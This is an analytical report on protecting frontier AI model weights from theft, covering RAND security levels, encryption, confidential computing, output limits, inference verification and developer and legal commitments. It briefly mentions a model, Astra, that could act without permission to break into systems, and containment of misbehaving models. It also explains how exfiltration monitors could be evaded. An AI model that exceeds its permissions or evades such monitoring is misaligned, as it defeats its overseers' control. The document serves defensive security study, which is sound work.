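In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was not yet achievable. It didn't think existing products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developing the missing protections might take around five years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise conclude that some of the measures needed to protect research methods from the strongest states could require government support and years of preparation.

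Some of RAND's experts thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker. At the other extreme, some claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

Thiergart thinks SL5 is worth attempting. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to give American developers the option of SL5 by May 2028. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. She expects progress to come from making systems radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker something else to exploit. She also doubts that AI companies could simply copy the government's methods, because many of their engineers are not American citizens, security clearances take too long, and few researchers would agree to move to a guarded site in the desert.

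Scale gives the pessimists a strong argument. A model that serves the public has to be loaded on thousands of chips, which come from many suppliers, need regular maintenance and must stay open to outside requests. The defender has to protect all of this for years, during which an OC5 attacker needs to find only one mistake. Companies may also avoid the most helpful measures, isolation and constant supervision, because they slow down the research they are meant to protect. A company under commercial pressure could easily settle for weaker security and still call it SL5.

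Much of the disagreement depends on what the weights are being used for. RAND would keep them on an isolated network except when the model is in production, and it calls for new hardware that would let requests in and answers out without exposing the weights. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could run a model at SL5 at all. A model that only the developer's own researchers use is easier to protect because it doesn't need a connection to the public. That would include the unreleased research models that a rival has most reason to steal. But agents that write code and run experiments need access to many other machines, so even an internal model is hard to isolate completely.

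People outside the companies don't seem to think the problem is close to being solved. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress that the United States couldn't safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) wrote to AI companies to ask whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls securing weights against the strongest attackers "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

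Better security would still be useful even if SL5 proved unattainable. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company that an OC4 operation can defeat is safe from them only if none chooses to target it. If the company reached SL4, a state would probably have to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the weights, and give up another top-priority target.

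## Technical measures that protect weights

After training, a developer stores the finished weights, copies them to the machines that serve customers and loads them into the chips' memory. The machines then send out answers. Each step gives a thief a different way to steal the weights. RAND's lists for its five security levels cover most of the defences, from ordinary office practice to devices that nobody has built yet.

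### Fewer copies and fewer people

Copies of weights tend to accumulate as researchers put one on a spare server for an experiment, engineers keep backups, and old versions stay where someone left them. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy. At SL2, RAND asks only that the company keep track of these copies. From SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and serving customers, and employees can't create another copy on their own. The machines that hold the weights do no other work, and the company doesn't share them with a cloud provider's other customers.

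Reducing the number of people with access is harder, because many employees have a good reason to work with the model. RAND therefore limits each kind of access separately. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, with a limit on how much data those programs can send back. Up to 50 may work with the weights freely in an isolated room with no outside network connection, where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Only 20 may copy the weights. Everyone else uses software that the security team has reviewed, which lets customers only send and receive text. Reviewers have to anticipate how someone could misuse a tool that looks harmless. For example, someone could run a tool that displays one weight at a time repeatedly until it had displayed them all.

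A monthly quota on how much data each researcher's account can take out protects against a few dishonest employees, but not against an intruder who has taken over most of the accounts, unless the company also caps the total. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. With a one-terabyte model, a single dishonest researcher could then take out 1.2% of the weights in a year, which is too little to be useful. An intruder using all 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60%, far above the total of 1% a year that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a safe limit.

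Some companies put a fake copy of the weights, as a decoy, on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to access. An alarm goes off if anyone does. Many of RAND's experts thought such decoys were ineffective.

### Approval by two people

From SL3, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each full copy of the weights, so that no employee can copy and steal them alone. Two people must also approve any change to the code that controls access. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing such a change and approving it. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change at night, approve it within a minute and finish the theft by morning.

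Dean's guess that about 0.5% of people with access are spies gives a rough idea of the benefit. If 20 people can make copies and any one of them can act alone, the chance that the group contains a spy is:

**1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%**

If two have to cooperate, the company is in danger only when the group contains at least two spies:

**1 − 0.995²⁰ − 20 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹ ≈ 0.45%**

The second risk is about a twentieth of the first. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee can ask who else might be willing, and because busy people approve requests without reading them.

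A security rule protects little if someone can bypass it. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach sensitive systems in an emergency or for legal reasons. Someone in a legal department may be able to obtain every encryption key in the company, and may be easier to fool than a security engineer.

### Encryption and the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. RAND asks for keys of at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits from SL2 upward. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all, so a thief could not realistically guess one. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, finds a lost backup or intercepts the file on its way between two data centres.

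The thief will therefore go after the key. The weights may fill two terabytes, but a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so measures that rely on the size of the weights, such as limits on outgoing data, don't protect the key. Companies therefore keep keys in a separate key-management system, which releases them only to people and programs whose identity it has verified. A thief who has copied the encrypted file must then break into that system too.

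If a cloud provider stores both the encrypted weights and the keys, its administrators could decrypt the weights, and so could an intruder who gained their access. The developer can keep the keys itself so that the provider can't read the weights. But the provider's machines need the key to run the model, and once they have it, the decrypted weights are in their memory, where an administrator might be able to copy them.

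Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the weights encrypted with it unreadable. This takes moments, whereas overwriting terabytes on many disks takes hours and may miss a backup. It also works on a copy that a thief has already taken, unless the thief has the key too or copied the decrypted weights from a machine's memory.

The developer also has to be sure that no spare key exists, although most organisations keep spares in case someone loses the original. At SL5, RAND forbids spares and every other way of recovering a key, so losing the key means losing the data permanently. That is a serious risk for a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. A developer could keep another copy of the weights encrypted under a different key, but it would then have to guard that copy too.

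### Confidential computing and attestation

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights when the model starts to run, because the chip has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while the model runs. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. Intel, AMD and Amazon sell versions of this, and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode for AI work.

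A developer who sends weights to a distant machine needs to know that the machine really has a protected area and that the right software is running in it. Attestation provides the proof. The details differ between products, but it works roughly like this:

1. The chip starts in its protected mode and calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
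2. The protected area creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
3. The chip puts the fingerprint and the public key into a report and signs the report with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software it has approved.
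5. If both checks succeed, the developer sends the weights, locked so that only this protected area can open them. The chip unlocks them there and runs the model.

If a dishonest administrator has changed the software, the fingerprints don't match and the developer doesn't send the weights. A hacker who later takes over the operating system sees only encrypted data. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe, so RAND wants auditors to examine the approved software and confirm that it can output only the model's answers.

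RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND didn't think the version for AI chips was ready for everyday use. According to *AI Security Priorities*, by 2026 Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that serve customers. The paper still describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems.

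Some of that gap is due to scale. A frontier model runs on many chips, so the operator has to protect each chip and the traffic between them. Manufacturers have no common standard for attestation, so a developer may have to check an AMD processor and the Nvidia chip beside it in different ways. Most of the work so far has also gone into protecting inference, but *AI Security Priorities* points out that training systems hold equally sensitive material, including unfinished versions of the weights that took months of computing to produce.

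Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips had no defence against physical attacks. In 2025 academic researchers published attacks that let a person with physical access to a server defeat the protections of some widely used processors and, in some cases, forge the attestation report. A forged report could lead a developer to send its weights to an unsafe machine. Confidential computing greatly reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but for now the developer must still trust whoever controls the building.

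### The secure weight module

Banks and internet companies keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. A secure weight module would protect a whole model's weights in the same way. RAND proposed something similar for SL5 in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* describes it in more detail.

Even with confidential computing, a server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. The module would leave out most of these components. It would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy memory. Its chip would perform only the operations needed to run the model. The weights would be stored in a separate part of memory from the prompts and answers, and the fixed connections between the two parts could not carry weights across.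 A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

Such a device might also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its main protections work. They probably couldn't do this for an ordinary processor, which has billions of transistors and a far more complicated design.

If the developer can't train the model inside such modules, RAND proposes that it train the model on a network with no outside connections and load the weights into the modules there. Only the sealed modules and small, carefully reviewed transfers of other data could then leave the network.

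The main difficulty is that today's security modules contain fairly simple chips, while this one would need to contain a powerful AI processor. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that making a device resist tampering by the strongest states would take 18 months to four years, and it projects that the complete module is several years away. The American standard for sealed devices, FIPS 140-3, doesn't explicitly cover such attackers. RAND's specification calls for "Security Level 6" under this standard, though the standard has only four levels.

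Someone would still have to manage the keys that control the modules. In current confidential computing, the chip manufacturer does this by default, which a developer or government might not accept for its most valuable model. The module also couldn't prevent distillation. Cryptographers spent decades proving that ordinary security modules don't leak their keys, but nobody has done comparable work on what a model's answers reveal.

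### Limits on outgoing data

If an intruder does reach the decrypted weights, the file still has to leave the building. Suppose a site sends out 20 gigabytes of text a day and the weights take up two terabytes. Even if every byte that left the site were stolen data, copying the file would take:

**2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 days**

In practice the theft would take longer, because customers would soon notice if they got no answers. A thief who used a tenth of the traffic would need 1,000 days, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

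An intruder could switch off a limit that exists only in software. At SL4, RAND requires a hardware limit, such as a cable that can't carry more than a certain amount of data. That limit would hold even if the intruder controlled every computer on the site.

One hundred days is a short time, because intrusions by advanced groups often go unnoticed for years. RAND also advises companies to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is, which reduces 100 days to at most ten. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress weights far more than standard practice would suggest, which reduces the margin further.

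The limit also has to be loose enough for the site's real traffic. The 1,000 chips and 10,000 running copies in the earlier example would produce nearly 200 gigabytes of text a day, enough to carry two terabytes in about ten days. A site that also produces speech, images or video needs a much looser limit. RAND suggests that the total leaving an SL4 site in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, and a site sending 20 gigabytes a day would send 73 times that amount. Spreading the same traffic over 73 sites would keep each one within the limit, but would require protecting 73 copies of the weights.

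RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that need not inconvenience anyone, while others thought they didn't work and would seriously harm legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different sites, because a strict limit suits a research model with few users much better than one that answers the public.

### Checking answers by running them again

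A limit on outgoing data applies equally to all data, even though a model's answers are largely predictable to anyone who has the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this predictability to tell real answers from altered ones. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. If the answer that was sent out differs by more than a little, it may have been altered.

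In the threat model, the attacker controls the server that runs the model and can change anything it sends out, and outside accomplices can send it any prompts they like. The defender has a second server that the attacker hasn't reached and a log that nobody can secretly edit, and can choose which answers to check in a way the attacker can't predict. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the weights can leave only through the model's answers, so the method doesn't protect against theft of a disk or copying over an unguarded network connection.

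The checking machine can process the prompt and the finished answer together in a single pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer again. It then calculates how likely the model was to choose each token with that seed.

Untampered answers don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. The check has to allow for these differences, and an attacker who stays within the allowance can still send a little data unnoticed.

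Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that an answer could carry and still pass the check, rather than guessing how an attacker would behave. They had four open models, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, write answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5% of the data in the answers, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

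The same reduction at the 20-gigabyte site would leave a thief 0.1 gigabytes a day.

| Protection | Most that could leave unnoticed | Time for 2 terabytes | Time with RAND's tenfold safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 gigabytes of text a day, unchecked | 20 GB a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| The same traffic, with answers checked | 0.1 GB a day | 55 years | 5.5 years |
| RAND's suggested SL4 limit, unchecked | 0.27 GB a day | 20 years | 2 years |

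On these figures, checking answers would protect a busy site better than a limit so strict that the site couldn't operate. But the figures come from small models and ordinary chats. An attacker could look for prompts that allow more legitimate variation in the answers, a possibility Rinberg and colleagues leave for later work. They also tested only standard text generation, while many operators now use a faster method called speculative decoding.

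False alarms could be a problem too. The paper gives the rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If a day's answers come to twenty gigabytes of text, or roughly 4.5 billion tokens, a developer who checked 1% of them would check about 45 million tokens. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the tests suggest, that would produce up to 450,000 false alarms a day at 1%, or 4,500 at 0.01%. Security staff couldn't investigate even 4,500 alarms a day individually. They would have to look for users or machines with unusually many alarms, and Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how.

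### Watermarks

A watermark helps a developer recognise its model after a theft. One kind is a secret phrase that draws an unusual response from a copy of the model. Another is a pattern in the weights, too faint to affect the model's answers. The developer can try the phrase on any public service but needs the suspect file to find the pattern. If each copy has a different pattern, the pattern can also show where a leak started.

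Brown and colleagues studied three defences that a developer can build into the model itself. They judged watermarks in the weights the most promising, because these took few resources to add and were reasonably hard to remove.

A watermark can protect weights only by making a thief worry about being caught. It doesn't stop anyone from taking or running the weights, and even clear proof of theft doesn't get them back. The risk of being caught may be enough to deter a company that wants to sell a service abroad and could face lawsuits or sanctions. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own computers has much less to fear, since the developer will never see the file or get to type in the phrase that reveals the watermark. A pattern in the weights also wouldn't carry over to a smaller model trained on the stolen model's answers.

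### What protection costs

Some of these measures slow the model down. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that a secure weight module should reduce performance by less than 10%, but this is a target for a device that doesn't exist. To make up for a 10% loss, an operator needs 11% more chips. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips, that would add about $1.9 million to the annual rental bill of $17.5 million. A company that spends $10 billion a year on running models would need another $1.1 billion. How much confidential computing slows a model depends on the chip, the model and the kind of work, and the agenda calls for better measurements because companies need them to decide whether to use it.

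Checking answers takes much less computing. A site that sends 20 gigabytes a day, at 2,000 bytes per answer, produces about ten million answers. If an attacker had altered 1% of them, checking a random 1% of all answers would reveal about 1,000 altered ones a day. Each check takes between a fifth and a third of the work of writing the answer, so this would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill. The checks also find software faults, so a developer might want them anyway.

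Security staff add to the cost. RAND expects a team of about 100 or more at SL4. At $500,000 per person, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half-day in the third quarter of 2026. Leading developers can afford that. New hardware could cost far more, especially if a developer had to replace chips it had already bought.

The loss of convenience may be the hardest drawback to accept. RAND says that many popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Most standard machine learning software would probably fail a strict review at SL4 because it relies on too many pieces of outside code. The company would have to secure that software at great expense or write its own. Confidential computing also prevents security staff from looking inside the protected area when they suspect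 a problem there.

At SL5, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose a failure, even if customers have to wait. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that reduce productivity and make collaboration harder. A developer could reserve the strictest rules for its best unreleased model, but that is the model its researchers most need to examine and change.

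## What developers have promised and what the law requires of them

Developers decide for themselves how many of these drawbacks to accept. Most large developers publish a policy on the dangers of their models, with a few pages on protecting weights. The most useful thing a company can disclose there is which attackers it expects to stop, because outsiders can't judge from a list of controls alone whether those controls are strong enough.

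### Six sets of promises

The policies compared here date from May 2024 to August 2026.

| Developer | Attackers it expects to stop | Attackers it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to weights, untargeted state hacking | States that target Anthropic, employees with access to weights |
| OpenAI | Malicious people inside and outside the company, not ranked by skill | Not specified |
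| Google DeepMind | Up to RAND's OC4 for the most dangerous models, as a recommendation | OC5, by implication |
| Meta | Hackers in general | Not specified |
| xAI | A motivated attacker who isn't a state | States, by implication |
| Z.ai | Not specified | Not specified |

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It also argues that one developer's security benefits society much less if the others don't match it.

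Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it still released the weights of its best models. For models with critical risks, Meta promised to prevent theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Z.ai publishes the weights of its main models, so it has fewer weights to protect. In December 2025, METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies, and Z.ai was not among them.

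None of the six developers appears to have published an outside assessment of whether its defences would stop a particular type of attacker. Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and OpenAI says its security programme follows the same standard. Certification shows that a company manages security systematically, but not that it could keep out an intelligence service.

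### Anthropic's exclusions

Anthropic gives the most detail about its attackers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these included more than 100 new security controls, such as limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights and a block on unapproved software on employees' devices. Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected them to eventually be low enough to make an unnoticed theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough.

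Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop a state that targets the company specifically, or about ten other groups with state-like resources. It also doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The bribed engineer in the earlier example would be one of these employees, so a company that met only this standard would fall short of RAND's SL3.

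Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it launched the first model under the standard. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic leaves out hostile states on the grounds that the model shouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That may be true of weapons, which the most capable states can already make, but it doesn't cover the compute that a rival state could save by stealing the model.

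Anthropic reported that outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it hires specialists to simulate attacks. It did not publish their findings. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it had expected to need.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April revision, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or significantly help groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. For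 models that could automate research, it says the industry should also be able to stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic's own plan is less specific. The company plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, run ambitious security research projects, and log all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for signs of trouble. It says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations. By April it had started the research projects, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

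The new policy is probably more realistic, because RAND also doubts that a company can withstand the strongest states without government help. But the policy lets Anthropic build a model it thinks needs SL4 without first reaching that level.

### OpenAI's stricter rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI says its protections for Critical models must hold against malicious people inside and outside the company, but that description does not distinguish a lone hacker from a spy agency. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggested that OpenAI discuss which attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic does.

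OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face and tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, stronger protection and encryption for weights, and more monitoring. The company also paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

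Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation, and an intruder who takes over one of them shouldn't be able to reach the internet or other internal networks from it. OpenAI also tests these barriers continuously with simulated attacks. Most of the measures are meant to contain a model that misbehaves, though isolating a network also makes theft harder. OpenAI doesn't say in either announcement which class of attacker the new rules should stop.

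OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways the model could cause severe harm in cyberspace: a malicious customer could misuse it, or the model could act without permission. It doesn't mention a third, that a thief could run Astra where OpenAI can't monitor it. This omission matters because a model that can break into well-defended systems would be especially useful to a hostile intelligence service.

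OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

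### The SL5 standard

None of the six developers promises to reach SL5. The most detailed public plan for reaching it is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force's technical group has grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, but this does not mean that either company has endorsed it.

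The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of those controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of the blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to change. For example, under one control, only authorised people may enter a facility without an escort, but each organisation decides what authorisation they need. The SL5 overlay requires the highest of its own five staff clearances, and requires two authorised people to be present at all times.

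Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers 43 controls and is deliberately incomplete, because Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take longest to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding that they need it. Most respondents in the Berkeley poll doubted that a crash programme could reach SL5 in six months. The plan is meant to avoid that problem by having developers do the slow work beforehand.

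Buildings are slow to secure because much of the protection is in their structure. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with shielding that stops radio signals from carrying information out. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them. A developer that has already filled an ordinary data centre with chips can't easily add all this.

Securing chips takes a long time because their makers have to include the security features before they finish the design. The standard calls for AI chips that protect their own memory even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine, encrypt what they send to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and the company doesn't claim that the chips withstand physical attacks. If making a device resist tampering by the strongest states takes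 four years, the longest estimate cited earlier, work begun in March 2026 would end in 2030, after the target date.

The company also has to vet its staff. Employees fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and applicants for the two highest levels go through interviews. The company has to repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level. Private investigators can search only the sources the law allows, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people well enough to guard against the strongest states without government help.

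The standard's protected network has no systems that the public can reach, so it avoids the problem of serving the public at SL5. The standard is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. The weights would sit in enclaves, which are small isolated networks, each in a single building, and researchers couldn't write and run code inside them interactively. Any transfer between enclaves above a strict limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. That could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, so Thiergart and colleagues are asking for ideas on how to do it.

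A company's own head of security may certify that a building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A government inspector would have less reason to pass a building that didn't meet the standard.

### What the law demands

California, New York and the European Union all regulate developers of the largest models. Their rules cover weight security, but none requires SL4 or SL5.

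California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. They must follow that framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less in its framework.

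Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so this rule would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model and used it quietly for research, even if the developer knew.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report stolen weights if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

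The European rules are more demanding. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, but each company can decide whether to defend against states. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone was injured. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

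In the United States, the defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including model weights. The department can write these requirements into its contracts, but they don't apply to developers that don't sell to it. A bill introduced in 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, but companies wouldn't have to follow it.

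These laws make some promises binding, but companies can choose which ones. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the European code. In it, the company promises encryption, monitoring and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate document. Either company could break a promise in its more ambitious policy without automatically breaking California's law.

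### Who should pay

A developer whose weights are stolen can still sell the model. Its losses depend mainly on whether the thief competes with it, and a foreign intelligence service probably won't. The developer's country could lose much more if the theft helps a rival country's army or AI research. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than is best for its country.

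Suppose that stronger security would cost $1 billion a year and cut the annual chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion. All these numbers are hypothetical. The yearly benefits would be:

**for the developer: 0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million**

**for the country as a whole: 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion**

The country would gain twice what the measures cost, but the developer would lose $800 million a year by adopting them. If the government paid at least that much, the developer would have a reason to agree. Taxpayers would gain more than they paid as long as the payment stayed below $1.8 billion.

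Competition makes the problem worse, because a thief can choose the easiest target. If three developers with similar models each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen this year, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. That falls only to 37% if one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, but to 6% if all three do. One developer's spending achieves little while its rivals remain easy to rob, which supports Anthropic's case for industry-wide rules. It also supports a legal minimum standard, since no developer would then lose ground to a less careful American competitor. The standard wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but they would have fewer American models to steal.

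The gap between private and national interests may narrow as developers use their best models for research instead of selling them. Thiergart and colleagues expect more and more of a model's value to come from this internal work. A company could lose its lead if such a model were stolen, so it would have a much stronger reason to pay for security. Even then, it wouldn't take into account the military consequences of a theft for its country.

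Only a government can warn companies about particular spies, check job applicants against secret records and give access to encryption equipment that private companies can't normally buy. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, suggests that regulators consult national security experts when they write security requirements, because many people in the industry have little experience with attacks by states. If taxpayers share the cost of security, the government would have good reason to insist on inspections, since companies would otherwise be tempted to take the money and certify their own security.

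### Deterring a theft

A government can also try to deter theft by threatening the thief with sanctions, criminal charges or cyberattacks. This costs developers nothing and doesn't slow their research.

The threat works only if the government is likely to discover the theft and identify the thief. In the January 2025 poll cited earlier, security specialists gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a state's theft within a month. If it could then identify the thief half the time, the thief would face punishment in about 24% of cases. The penalty would have to be more than four times as large as the thief's gain to outweigh it on average. A state that hoped to catch up in AI research might accept a very large penalty.

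The punishments so far have been much smaller. Linwei Ding's sentence was short, and the United States did not sanction the organisations linked to him until almost three years after his downloads. Harsher retaliation could start a wider conflict, and so could a mistaken accusation over a theft that never happened. Sanctions might deter a company that sells its products abroad, but they are a poor substitute for security when the thief is an intelligence service.

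### Objections to very strict security

Developers worry most about slower research. OpenAI says its stricter rules have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Monitoring the models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used by the monitored work. OpenAI took most of these measures to contain its own models, but protecting weights from theft by states would probably cause similar delays.

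The earlier example of a seven-point gap gives a rough way to weigh the delay against the theft. After 21 months, the leader was 14 points ahead without a theft and 7 points ahead with one, if the follower kept its old pace. Suppose that strict security prevents the theft but slows the leader by 10%, from 14 points a year to 12.6, while the follower still gains 10. The lead after 21 months is then:

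**7 + 1.75 × (12.6 − 10) ≈ 11.6 points**

On average, the leader is better off with strict security if the chance of theft without it is above 35%. That threshold falls to about 18% if security slows research by 5%, and rises to 70% if it slows research by 20%. The thresholds would be higher if strict security sometimes failed, and lower if the stolen model also sped up the follower's research. The case for SL5 therefore depends heavily on how much it slows research, which is untested because no frontier developer has yet operated at SL5.

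Strict security also makes a company harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Academics, journalists and independent testers need information about a model to find its faults, and a developer could use the fear of spies as an excuse to withhold that information. Anthropic already removes sensitive details from the risk reports it publishes. An outside reviewer with the right clearance could see the full version, but the public would have to trust the reviewer.

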